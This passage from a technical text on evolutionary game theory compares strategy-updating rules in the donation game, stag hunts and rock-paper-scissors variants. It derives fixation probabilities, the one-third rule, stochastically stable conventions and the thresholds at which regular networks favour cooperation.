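The table lists the equations for the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. The times depend on how often people revise their strategies, so comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons down a column.

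| Rule | Rate of change of x | Time from 90% to 10% | Time from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation (replicator) | −cx(1 − x) | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | −x(1 − x) tanh(βc/2) | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Moran process, w = 0.1 | −wc x(1 − x)/(1 + w(b − c)x) | 53 | 24 |
| Direct pairwise comparison (Smith) | −cx | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Excess payoff (BNN) | −cx² | 8.9 | 90 |
| Best response | −x | 2.2 | 2.3 |
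| Logit, η = 0.5 | 1/(1 + exp(c/η)) − x | never | never |

Cooperation goes extinct under every rule except logit. The BNN dynamic takes ten times as long to eliminate the last few cooperators as to convert the first 80% of the population to defection, because defectors by then earn almost no more than the average.

Under logit choice, the population settles at 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12% cooperators, even if everyone defects at the start, because players choose cooperation by mistake at a constant rate. If η falls to 0.1, the share drops to about 0.005%. Under the Fermi rule, players can only copy strategies already present, so noise in their copying cannot sustain a losing strategy.

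Noise also affects games in which cooperation can win. In the stag hunt from the first section, with payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 2, the advantage of cooperators is 2x − 1. If η is below 0.5, logit choice has a stable state with few cooperators, another with many, and an unstable state between them at one half. If η is above 0.5, the two outer states disappear and the share of cooperators goes to one half from any starting point.

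### One game, two predictions

In the donation game the rules disagree mostly about speed. With three strategies they can disagree about who wins, even though everyone meets everyone and the payoffs are the same. Sandholm gives an example due to Russell Golman and Scott Page, which contains a number k. With k = 10 the payoffs are:

| Payoff to the row strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
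|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Strategy 2 | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each strategy starts with a third of the population, strategy 2 earns about −331, so under the replicator equation its share falls almost immediately to near zero. With strategy 2 nearly gone, strategy 1 earns more than strategy 3 and takes over.

Under best response, people first move to strategy 3, which earns 0 while the other two have negative payoffs. The shares of strategies 1 and 2 shrink together. Once fewer than one person in 500 uses strategy 1, strategy 2 has the highest payoff, and everyone moves to it. They can do so even if no one still uses strategy 2, because they calculate their best reply instead of copying someone else.

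### Rest points and Nash equilibria

A population is at a Nash equilibrium if nobody could earn more by switching strategies. An updating rule satisfies Nash stationarity if, in every game, the rest points of its mean dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Purely imitative rules fail this test because they never introduce an absent strategy. In the donation game, for example, −cx(1 − x) is zero when everyone cooperates. A population following an imitative rule comes to rest whenever all the strategies in use earn the same, even if an unused one would earn more. Sandholm notes that these extra rest points are never stable and that a population with every strategy present at the start never converges to one. The failure therefore matters in a large population only if a strategy is completely absent, though in a small population chance can remove a strategy.

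The rest points of the Smith dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria. Nobody leaves a strategy with the highest payoff, so when the population is at rest, nobody can be switching to one either. Anyone using a strategy with a lower payoff would be switching to the best one at a positive rate, so everyone must already have the highest payoff, which makes the state a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium no switch raises a player's payoff, so nobody moves.

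The BNN dynamic also has Nash stationarity, but people have to know the average payoff of the whole population. Best response has it too, in a form adapted to ties, if people can notice arbitrarily small differences in payoff. Logit choice lacks it because its rest points reflect people's mistakes. In Sandholm's comparison of the five basic dynamics, the Smith dynamic is the only one that has Nash stationarity, responds smoothly to payoffs, requires people to know no more than two payoffs, and makes growth rates correlate positively with payoffs.

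Adding a little direct comparison to imitation is enough to move a population away from full cooperation. If people in the donation game use proportional imitation 99% of the time and direct pairwise comparison 1% of the time, then dx/dt = −cx(1 − 0.99x). When everyone cooperates, this equals −0.01c, so cooperation starts to decline.

### Strictly dominated strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the rest of the population does. In the donation game, defection strictly dominates cooperation. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, and one might expect any sensible updating rule to eliminate it.

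The replicator equation does. If i and j are two strategies, the equation implies that the ratio of their shares changes at the rate

d(xᵢ/xⱼ)/dt = (xᵢ/xⱼ)(πᵢ − πⱼ).

If j dominates i, the right-hand side is always negative. With a constant payoff gap of 0.31, the ratio of i to j falls by a factor of 22 every ten units of time, no matter what the other strategies do. The same argument covers every imitative rule under which a higher payoff means higher per-capita growth. A strategy can also be dominated by a random mixture of several strategies when no single strategy dominates it. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) shows that a condition on growth rates, convex monotonicity, guarantees elimination in this case too. If growth depends only on current payoffs and violates the condition, such a strategy survives in some games.

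Under innovative rules, by contrast, strictly dominated strategies can survive. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that for any dynamic meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The dynamic must change continuously with payoffs and shares, its growth rates must correlate positively with payoffs whenever the population is moving, and its rest points must all be Nash equilibria. Finally, if an unused strategy is a best reply at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, some people must start to use it. The Smith and BNN dynamics meet all four conditions.

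Their simplest example begins with rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1 and a loss costs 2. Because losses hurt more than wins help, the population does not settle at the even mixture, and under the Smith and BNN dynamics its shares circle around it forever. Now add a fourth strategy, "twin", which earns the same as scissors minus a penalty d:

| Payoff to the row strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
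|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin | −2 − d | 1 − d | −d | −d |

First suppose that d = 0. Scissors and twin then have the same payoff, so under the Smith dynamic, users of rock and paper switch to each at the same rate. People leave each strategy in proportion to the number using it. If 20% play scissors and 10% play twin, twice as many people leave scissors as leave twin, but equal numbers join each, so the gap closes. The population ends up on a cycle with as many twins as scissors.

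A small penalty d makes scissors strictly dominate twin. Because the dynamic responds continuously to payoffs, the cycle shifts only slightly, and twin stays in use. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of twin to scissors stays constant at d = 0 instead of returning to equality, and any positive penalty drives it to zero.

Hofbauer and Sandholm computed how large the penalty can be before the dominated strategy fades. The entries are the largest d at which its share keeps returning to the given level:

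| Share of twin | BNN | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| At least 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| At least 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

These penalties are large for a game whose payoffs range from −2 to 1. Twin does better under the Smith dynamic because players compare its payoff with their own, and a rock player who is losing badly finds even a penalized version of scissors attractive.

A dominated strategy can survive when imitation is mixed with a small amount of direct comparison. Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine parts of the replicator equation with one part of the Smith dynamic in a version of the game where the payoff from a loss is −1.1, and the dominated strategy persisted. They conclude that the classical results on elimination are fragile. Best response eliminates dominated strategies because they are never the best reply, but not if people respond to payoffs with a little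 noise, as under logit choice.

Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that a person who notices that a strategy is dominated will stop using it, but they doubt that people in large and complicated games always notice. A stronger restriction on their theorem is that, under their four conditions, dominated strategies can survive only if the population keeps moving. If it comes to rest, it does so at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that cooperation can survive in the donation game, where the Smith and BNN dynamics go straight to universal defection.

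Mertikopoulos and Viossat attribute the survival of dominated strategies to an advantage for rare strategies, and show that imitation can also create this advantage. For example, a person revising their strategy might meet someone at random and, if that person uses the same strategy, try once more to find someone who uses a different one. Users of a common strategy make the second attempt more often, so it raises their switching rate by a larger proportion. If people copy the person they find at a rate equal to that person's payoff, and one strategy always earns 1 while the other always earns 0.8, a third of the population ends up using the worse strategy.

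The donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 works the same way if one adds 2 to every payoff to keep the rates positive. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate 2x²(1 − x)(1 − 5x), which is positive below 20% and negative above it. A well-mixed population of imitators therefore keeps 20% cooperators indefinitely without any innovation, even though cooperation is strictly dominated. Adding 1 instead of 2 makes cooperation die out, while adding 3 raises its share to 32%, because a larger constant weakens selection.

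## Calculating takeover and long-run abundance in a finite population

The equations of the previous section describe populations so large that the effects of chance average out. In a group of four, or even a hundred, cooperation can spread by luck although defectors earn more. Without mutation, luck and selection eventually leave everyone with the same strategy. We can therefore assess a new strategy by its fixation probability, the chance that it spreads from a single individual to the whole population.

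### The fixation formula

Suppose that i of the N people in a population cooperate, and that this number changes by at most one per step, as it does under the Fermi rule and the Moran process. Mathematicians call such a process a birth-death chain, a name that has nothing to do with the order of events in birth-death updating. Let Tᵢ⁺ be the probability that the number of cooperators rises in the next step, Tᵢ⁻ the probability that it falls, and φᵢ the probability that i cooperators eventually take over. After one step the population has i + 1, i − 1 or still i cooperators, so

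φᵢ = Tᵢ⁺φᵢ₊₁ + Tᵢ⁻φᵢ₋₁ + (1 − Tᵢ⁺ − Tᵢ⁻)φᵢ.

Rearranging gives

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁), where γᵢ = Tᵢ⁻/Tᵢ⁺.

So each extra cooperator raises the chance of takeover by γᵢ times as much as the one before. The first cooperator raises it from 0 to φ₁, the second adds γ₁φ₁, the third adds γ₁γ₂φ₁, and so on. With N cooperators the takeover is complete, so all these increments add up to 1 and

φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁).

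If payoffs have no effect, upward and downward steps are equally likely, so every γᵢ is 1 and φ₁ = 1/N. Selection favours a takeover if φ₁ is above this neutral benchmark and opposes it if φ₁ is below.

The formula for fixation probability contains only ratios of downward to upward steps, so a rule under which people hardly ever revise gives the same result as one under which they revise constantly, as long as the ratios are the same.

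### One cooperator among three defectors

Four people play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and each person's payoff is the average over games with the other three. A lone cooperator earns −1, while each defector meets the cooperator in one game out of three and earns 5/3. Defectors earn 8/3 more than cooperators whether there are one, two or three cooperators.

Under the Fermi rule, γᵢ = exp(−β × payoff advantage of cooperators), which equals exp(0.267) = 1.306 in every state when β = 0.1. Under the Moran process with fitness 1 + β × payoff, γᵢ is a defector's fitness divided by a cooperator's.

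| Cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | γ, Fermi | γ, Moran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.67 | 1.306 | 1.296 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 1.306 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 5 | 1.306 | 1.216 |

For the Fermi rule, the sum in the formula is 1 + 1.306 + 1.705 + 2.226 = 6.236, so the cooperator takes over with probability 0.160. For the Moran process, the sum is 1 + 1.296 + 1.620 + 1.971 = 5.887, which gives a probability of 0.170. Both are well below the neutral value of 0.25. The Moran process gives the cooperator a better chance because everyone's fitness rises as cooperators multiply, so the fixed payoff gap becomes a smaller relative disadvantage.

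Cooperators cannot help themselves, so in a group of N each defector has one more potential helper than each cooperator, and the payoff gap is c + b/(N − 1) instead of c. Raising the benefit b from 5 to 10 therefore lowers the cooperator's chance of taking over under the Fermi rule from 0.160 to 0.116. The extra term vanishes in a large population, which is why b dropped out of the equation for Fermi copying there.

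Most of the difference between the rules disappears when selection is weak. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) expanded the fixation probability in powers of β and found that, after rescaling β, the term proportional to β is the same for the Moran process and a wide class of copying rules. In the four-person example this approximation is 0.25 − β. At β = 0.01 it matches the Fermi rule and the Moran process, which both give 0.240. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.150, below both exact answers, and at β = 1 it gives −0.75, which cannot be a probability. The exact probability at β = 1 is about 1 in 3,200 under the Fermi rule and zero under the Moran process, because the lone cooperator's fitness is 1 − 1 = 0 and it never reproduces.

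Under proportional imitation, cooperators also have exactly zero chance of taking over if people compare average payoffs. Nobody copies a lower earner, so the number of cooperators can only fall, and a lone defector among cooperators takes over with certainty. Chance affects only how long this takes. If people compare payoffs from single games, cooperators who met another cooperator sometimes earn more than defectors, so chance can also affect which strategy takes over.

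The formula does not cover the Wright–Fisher process, where the number of cooperators can change by more than one per step, so one has to solve for all the transitions between states together. *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics* does this for four students who cite either a textbook or a preprint and do better if they cite the same thing. At a selection intensity of 1, a single student who switches to the preprint converts the group with probability 0.234 under the Moran process and 0.173 under Wright–Fisher. The fitness function is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from whether students are replaced one at a time or all at once. Under the Fermi rule, the probability is 0.166.

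### When the Moran process and Fermi copying agree

The 0.160 and 0.170 above come from a Moran process with linear fitness. With exponential fitness, exp(β × payoff), the ratio of a defector's fitness to a cooperator's is exp(0.267) in every state. This is the same γ as under the Fermi rule, so the Moran process also gives 0.160. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, proved that this is the only such match between the two kinds of model.

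Their theorem compares two families of rules in a well-mixed population of fixed size, with two strategies and no mutation. In one family, individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness f(β × payoff), where β is the selection intensity and f is positive and increasing, and each offspring replaces a random individual. In the other, an individual looks at one other individual and copies it with probability g, which depends only on β times the payoff difference and increases with it. If a rule from one family gives the same fixation probabilities as a rule from the other in all games and at all selection intensities, f must be exponential. If also g(z) + g(−z) = 1, so that an individual is as likely to copy someone whose payoff is higher by a given amount as not to copy someone whose payoff is lower by that amount, then g must be the Fermi function.

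The proof starts with games in which one strategy always earns u and the other always earns v, measured in units of 1/β. Every γ in the fixation formula is then the same, and φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹). This expression falls steadily as γ grows, so two rules can only give the same φ₁ if they have the same γ. Hence, whatever the two payoffs are,

f(u)/f(v) = g(u − v)/g(v − u).

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between u and v, so the left-hand side must too. Adding a constant to both payoffs must therefore leave the ratio of the fitnesses unchanged, and only exponential functions have this property. Then g(z)/g(−z) = exp(λz) for some positive constant λ. Because g(z) + g(−z) = 1, this gives g(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−λz)). Conversely, if the equation holds, the two rules have equal ratios in every state of every game, including games with more than two players.

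Dropping the requirement that g(z) + g(−z) = 1 allows other copying rules, but they are all Fermi functions multiplied by some function h(z) with h(z) = h(−z). For example, halving every copying probability changes how often people switch but not the ratio of upward to downward steps.

More freedom comes from letting people respond to both payoffs and not just to their difference. Then every fitness function has a matching copying rule, in which a person copies the other with probability

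f(other)/(f(own) + f(other)).

With f = 1 + 0.1 × payoff, a defector in the four-person example copies the lone cooperator with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 1.167) = 0.44, and the cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.56. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 1.296, as in the Moran column of the table, and the cooperator takes over with probability 0.170. The result therefore depends on whether payoffs count through their difference or through the ratio of fitnesses, rather than on whether players reproduce or imitate.

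The mismatch is largest under strong selection. Suppose a newcomer always earns 1 and the other three people always earn 2. As β grows without limit, the newcomer's chance of taking over goes to zero under the Fermi rule. Under the Moran process with linear fitness, the background fitness of 1 becomes negligible and the ratio of the others' fitness to the newcomer's approaches 2, so the newcomer's chance approaches 1/(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 1/15.

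Even the matched pair differs in the gradient of selection, Tᵢ⁺ − Tᵢ⁻, which is the average change in the number of cooperators per step. An earlier version of the paper, *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014), argues that no choice of f and g can make the gradients under the Moran process and pairwise copying equal in all games. Under the Moran process the gradient contains the average fitness, which depends on how many people use each strategy even if the payoffs do not. Under pairwise copying it contains only the payoffs and the number of possible pairs.

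In the four-person example with exponential fitness and β = 0.1, the number of cooperators falls under the Moran process by an average of 0.047 per step when there is one cooperator and 0.053 when there are three. Under the Fermi rule, it falls by 0.025 in both cases. The Moran process is therefore 1.9 times as fast in one state and 2.1 times as fast in the other, so rescaling time by a constant cannot make the rules agree. A cooperator has the same chance of taking over under both rules, but the time the group needs to become uniform differs, so a modeller could still tell the rules apart using data on the speed of change.

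### The one-third rule

In a donation game, the newcomer is at a disadvantage however common its strategy becomes. In a stag hunt, a lone stag hunter does badly at first but would do well if enough others joined. Under the replicator equation, stag hunting dies out when it starts with a single player in a large population, because its share begins below the unstable equilibrium x*. In a finite population, chance may carry the strategy past this threshold, after which selection favors it.

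In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues found that in a large population under weak selection, this makes takeover more likely than the neutral 1/N if x* is below one third.

One can see where the third comes from by looking at the fixation formula. Let Δᵢ be the payoff advantage of stag hunters when there are i of them. Under weak selection γᵢ is about 1 − βΔᵢ, and a product of several such ratios is about 1 minus β times the sum of the corresponding advantages. The ratio γ₁ appears in all N − 1 products in the formula, γ₂ in N − 2 of them, and γ_N₋₁ in only one. Hence

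φ₁ ≈ 1/N + (β/N²)[(N − 1)Δ₁ + (N − 2)Δ₂ + … + Δ_N₋₁].

Stag hunters' payoffs when they are few therefore count for much more than their payoffs when they are nearly the whole population. The weighted average number of stag hunters is (N + 1)/3. Because Δᵢ is linear in i, the bracket has the same sign as the advantage at that number, which is about one third of a large population. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) reports an equivalent explanation in terms of encounters, in which an individual meets users of the old strategy on average twice as often as users of the new one.

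Two stag hunts illustrate the rule. Both use the notation of the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. With S = −0.2 and T = 0.4, x* is 0.25, so stag hunting should spread more easily than by chance. With S = −0.4 and T = 0.4, x* is 0.4, so it should spread less easily. Under the Fermi rule with N = 100 and β = 0.01, a single stag hunter's chance of taking over is 1.03% in the first game and 0.96% in the second, compared with 1% by luck alone.

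These differences are tiny because selection is weak. In the game with x* = 0.25, stag hunters earn less than hare hunters until there are 27 of them, yet selection still favours their takeover when they start from a single individual.

The prediction needs a reasonably large group. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, give the exact condition for weak selection as

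a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4),

where a and b are the payoffs of the new strategy against itself and against the old one, and c and d are the payoffs of the old strategy against the new one and against itself. (These letters describe any two-strategy game, so b and c here are not the benefit and cost of the donation game.) In the stag hunt with x* = 0.25, a = 1, b = −0.2, c = 0.4 and d = 0, and the condition reduces to N > 11. In a group of ten, selection opposes the stag hunter despite the one-third rule.

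Mathematicians have proved the one-third rule for the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes and for a broad class of models from population genetics. Wu and colleagues showed in 2010 that it also holds for any pairwise copying rule under which people sometimes copy an equal earner and the copying probability has a non-zero slope at equal payoffs. The rule fails when the copying probability is 1/(1 + exp(−(β × payoff difference)³)). This function is flat where payoffs are equal, so the terms in β and β² vanish from the expansion of the takeover probability, and the sign of the first remaining term does not in general change at one third. The function describes people who ignore small differences in payoff and react sharply to large ones.

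Strong selection and changes in population size cause more ordinary departures. In the game with x* = 0.25, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the stag hunter's chance from 1.03% to 1.15%, but at β = 1 it is 0.25%, a quarter of the neutral value. Selection is then so strong that the newcomers rarely get past the first 26 steps by chance. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* argues that weak-selection results for finite populations do not in general carry over to stronger selection. Simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that in a growing population the fixation probability can increase with selection intensity even when x* is one third or more.

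### Adding mutation

Under the one-third rule, both strategies in a game can be less likely to take over from a single newcomer than a neutral strategy would be. In the stag hunt with x* = 0.4, stag hunters face a barrier of 0.4 and hare hunters a barrier of 0.6, both above one third. To find which strategy is more common in the long run, we have to let mutation keep reintroducing both and compare how easily each replaces the other.

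Suppose mutations are so rare that the population has become uniform again before the next one occurs, and that they are equally likely in both directions. The population then jumps between all-stag and all-hare, and the share of time it spends in each depends on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. Writing the fixation formula from the other end of the chain shows that this ratio is the product of all the γs:

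(chance of a lone hare hunter)/(chance of a lone stag hunter) = γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁.

With x* = 0.4, N = 100 and β = 0.01, a lone hare hunter takes over under the Fermi rule with probability 0.88% and a lone stag hunter with probability 0.96%. The ratio of the first probability to the second is exp(−0.09) = 0.914, so the population hunts stag about 52% of the time. At β = 1 the ratio is exp(−9) and the population hunts stag more than 99.9% of the time, although a switch in either direction takes very long to happen.

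In the four-person donation game, the product is 2.23 under the Fermi rule and 1.97 under the Moran process with linear fitness. Everybody cooperates 31% of the time under the Fermi rule and 34% of the time under the Moran process.

More frequent mutation keeps both strategies present, and the two fixation probabilities no longer settle the matter. Antal and colleagues nevertheless proved that one simple condition decides which strategy is more abundant on average, at every mutation rate and every selection intensity:

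a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

Their argument uses symmetry. If the two sides are equal, strategy A's payoff advantage when j people use it equals its disadvantage when N − j people use it. A step up from j users is then as likely as a step down from N − j users, so in the long run the population spends equal time at j and N − j, and both strategies are equally common. Raising a or b makes upward steps more likely and downward steps less likely in every state, so A becomes more common.

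The condition is also equivalent to A earning more than B when half the population uses each. Long-run abundance therefore depends on payoffs at that point, whereas a newcomer's chance of takeover depends on payoffs when one third of the population uses its strategy. In the donation game, the condition's left side minus its right side is −2(benefit + cost × (N − 1)), which is always negative, so cooperators remain below half of the population whatever the benefit. They can exceed half under rules based on one's own payoff.

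In other games, population size can change which strategy is more abundant. Antal and colleagues give an example with payoffs a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. Strategy A is more abundant in populations of 19 or more, strategy B in populations of 17 or fewer, and at 18 they are equal. Population size has this effect because individuals don't play against themselves.

The proof requires payoffs that add up over encounters and a rule that depends on payoffs only through their difference. The Fermi rule and the Moran process with exponential fitness meet the second requirement, but the Moran process with linear fitness does so only under weak selection. For example, suppose that in a population of four, two cooperators who meet earn 6 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3, and everybody else earns 0. Both sides of the condition are then 12, so under the Fermi rule cooperation and defection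 are equally common at any β.

Under the Moran process with fitness 1 + payoff, a lone cooperator has fitness 1 against a defector's 2, and three cooperators each have fitness 5 against the lone defector's 4. The payoff gap is one point in both cases, but defectors are twice as fit as the cooperator in the first, while cooperators are only 25% fitter than the defector in the second. Multiplying the ratios of defector to cooperator fitness for one, two and three cooperators gives 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6, so with rare mutation everybody cooperates only 38% of the time.

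### Which convention survives rare mistakes

Economists have asked a similar question about conventions. In a stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare are both stable conventions because nobody gains by deviating alone. The stag convention is payoff-dominant, meaning that everybody earns more under it. The hare convention may still be risk-dominant, meaning that hunting hare earns more against somebody equally likely to hunt either. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, hunting stag earns 0.2 on average against such a person and hunting hare earns 0.3, so the hare convention is risk-dominant. The unstable equilibrium is at x* = 0.6.

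*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population that always moves towards the strategy with the higher average payoff, except that people occasionally make mistakes. Best response is the extreme case, in which everybody who revises switches at once. Suppose twelve people play the stag hunt. In each round, each person first changes strategy by mistake with a small probability ε, and then everybody adopts the strategy that earns more on average against the resulting population. Stag hunting pays better if at least nine people do it, so it takes nine mistakes in the same round to move the population from hare to stag, but only four to move it from stag to hare.

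With ε = 1%, four or more simultaneous mistakes happen about once in 215,000 rounds, and nine or more about once in five million billion rounds. The population spends less than one round in ten billion at the stag convention. This share goes to zero as ε approaches zero, because the wait to leave the hare convention grows as a higher power of 1/ε than the wait to leave the stag convention. Economists call the hare convention stochastically stable because the population spends almost all its time there in this limit. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), in the same issue of *Econometrica*, showed that people who choose best replies to incomplete information about past play also typically spend almost all of their time at one convention, which in a two-strategy coordination game is the risk-dominant one.

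A long-run prediction of this kind can be irrelevant in practice. The hare convention prevails only after the population has left the stag convention, which takes two billion rounds on average when ε = 0.1%. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's 1993 observation that such switches can take extremely long. They can be faster if the population can move through a series of nearby stable states.

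Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) obtained the opposite result in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* by changing one assumption. In their model, people meet one random partner per round, and the population moves towards the strategy whose users actually did better in that round. This is a form of imitation, because people copy the more successful strategy even if it succeeded by luck.

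If two of the same twelve people at the hare convention hunt stag by mistake, they meet each other with probability 1/11. When they do, both earn 1, everybody else earns 0, and all twelve hunt stag in the next round. Best responders would have stayed with hares because only two of the twelve hunted stag.

Leaving the stag convention now takes three mistakes. If three hare hunters all meet stag hunters, they earn 0.6 each, while the nine stag hunters average (6 × 1 − 3 × 0.6)/9 = 0.47. Two hare hunters are not enough, because the ten stag hunters would still average 0.68. Leaving the hare convention takes only two mistakes, which are much more likely than three when mistakes are rare, so the stag convention survives.

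| Rule for twelve people, S = −0.6, T = 0.6 | Share of time at the stag convention |
|---|---|
| Best response to average payoffs, 1% mistakes | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| Moran process, fitness 1 + payoff, rare mutation | 6% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1, rare mutation | 10% |
| Imitation of the last round's better strategy, 1% mistakes | 80% |
| The same, 0.1% mistakes | 97% |

Copying by itself does not produce the stag convention, as the rows for the Moran process and the Fermi rule show. Both compare average payoffs, which in this game favour hare hunting until nine of the twelve people hunt stag. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, random matching helps stag hunters by giving a couple of them the chance to look successful.

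In *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, Miękisz examined how the result depends on population size. If there are fewer than (2a − b − c)/(a − c) people (five in the example), with a, b and c defined as before, one mistake is enough to leave the payoff-dominant convention, and the risk-dominant one survives. The result also fails in large populations if people revise one at a time. For any fixed low mistake rate, a sufficiently large population then spends almost all its time near the risk-dominant convention, because luck mostly averages out over many matches. Robson and Vega-Redondo let the mistake rate go to zero with the population fixed, whereas Miękisz let the population grow with the mistake rate fixed, and the order of these limits decides the outcome. Predicting the outcome for a particular population therefore requires actual values for its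 size and mistake rate.

The long-run outcome also depends on the source of the noise. In *Universality of weak selection* and similar models, learning is noisy, so a population can leave a convention after a single mutation. Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through* also studies noisy learners, who may end up at a different convention from people who maximise their payoff and only rarely make a mistake.

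In 1996 James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved the even more awkward result that a suitable choice of mistake rates can select any stable state. In the best-response example, the hare convention won because leaving it takes nine mistakes, while leaving the stag convention takes four. This assumes people make mistakes at the same rate under both conventions. Suppose instead that stag hunters, who are doing well, deviate with probability 0.1%, and that hare hunters, who are dissatisfied, deviate with probability 10%. Four stag hunters then deviate together about once in two billion rounds, and nine hare hunters about once in six million, so the population hunts stag more than 99% of the time.

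## Finding when a regular network favours cooperation

In a well-mixed donation game, cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. On a network, individuals play with, and copy or replace, only their neighbours. Strategies spread locally, so cooperators tend to have other cooperators as neighbours and receive more help than defectors. Whether this extra help outweighs the cost of cooperating depends on the updating rule.

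In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) worked out when a regular network, where everyone has k neighbours, favours cooperation. They assumed weak selection and a population size N much larger than k. They defined selection as favouring cooperation if a single cooperator placed at random among defectors has a probability above 1/N of taking over the population, and a single defector among cooperators has a probability below 1/N.

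| Rule | Selection favours cooperation if | k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | yes |
| Imitation-with-self | b/c > k + 2 | no, but yes if b is above 6 |
| Birth-death, Fermi rule | never | no, however large b is |

### How many neighbours cooperate

An exact calculation is difficult because a cluster of cooperators can break into pieces of many shapes. Ohtsuki and colleagues instead used pair approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. It assumes that the chance a neighbour cooperates depends on the individual's own strategy but not on the strategies of individuals further away. The approximation is exact on an infinite tree, which has no loops, and works well on large random regular networks, where short loops are rare.

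Let q(C|C) be the probability that a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q(C|D) the same probability for a neighbour of a defector. Under weak selection, the overall share of cooperators x drifts slowly, while these probabilities settle quickly because neighbourhoods change with every replacement. We can therefore calculate the probabilities as if payoffs had no effect.

Suppose that a cooperator's copy replaces a defector. One neighbour of the new cooperator is its parent, which certainly cooperates. The other k − 1 were neighbours of a defector, so each cooperates with probability q(C|D). The number of links between cooperators therefore rises by 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) on average. When a defector's copy replaces a cooperator, the parent is a defector and the number of such links falls by (k − 1)q(C|C). Without selection the two events are equally common, so the number of links stops changing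 when

(k − 1)[q(C|C) − q(C|D)] = 1.

On average, a cooperator thus has exactly one more cooperator among k − 1 of its neighbours than a defector does. For example, with k = 4 and 30% cooperators, q(C|C) is 0.533 and q(C|D) is 0.2, so three neighbours include an average of 1.6 cooperators for a cooperator and 0.6 for a defector.

McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, found the same equilibrium for the birth-death, death-birth, imitation-with-self and Fermi rules. All four rules cluster cooperators equally, and their thresholds for cooperation differ because the rules differ in which individuals compete.

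### Competitors one step and two steps apart

Under death-birth, the neighbours of an empty site compete for it, and they are two steps away from each other. Suppose that one is a cooperator and another a defector. Both received the same help from the individual that died, so we can leave it out. From the other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator receives b(k − 1)q(C|C) and the defector b(k − 1)q(C|D). The cooperator also pays c for each of its k neighbours. The difference is

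b − kc,

which gives the rule b/c > k. In the example with 30% cooperators, the cooperator earns 5 × 1.6 − 4 = 4 and the defector 5 × 0.6 = 3. With six neighbours each, the one extra cooperator would still bring 5, but helping everybody would cost 6.

Under birth-death, a birth changes the number of cooperators only if the parent and the neighbour it replaces use different strategies, so the relevant comparison is between a cooperator and an adjacent defector. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and the defector earns kc more because it gives none. In the example, the cooperator still earns 4 but the defector earns 5 × 1.6 = 8. The difference between their payoffs does not depend on the benefit b, as in a well-mixed population. The Fermi rule also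 compares adjacent individuals and gives the same result.

Under imitation-with-self, an individual's neighbours compete with each other and with the individual itself. If each individual has k = 4 neighbours, there are six pairs of neighbours and four pairs that include the individual. In pair approximation, two neighbours of the same individual use different strategies 4/3 times as often as two adjacent individuals do. Contests between a cooperating and a defecting neighbour are therefore twice as common as contests between the individual and a neighbour with the other strategy. The cooperator's payoff advantage is b − 4c in the first kind of contest and −4c in the second. Selection favours cooperation if 2(b − 4c) − 4c > 0, or b/c > 6. The same calculation for any k gives b/c > k + 2.

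Ohtsuki and colleagues derive this threshold by noting that imitation-with-self is death-birth updating on a network in which everyone is also their own neighbour. Both ends of a link from an individual to itself are at that individual, so the link adds 2 to k.

### Fitness can act at birth or at death

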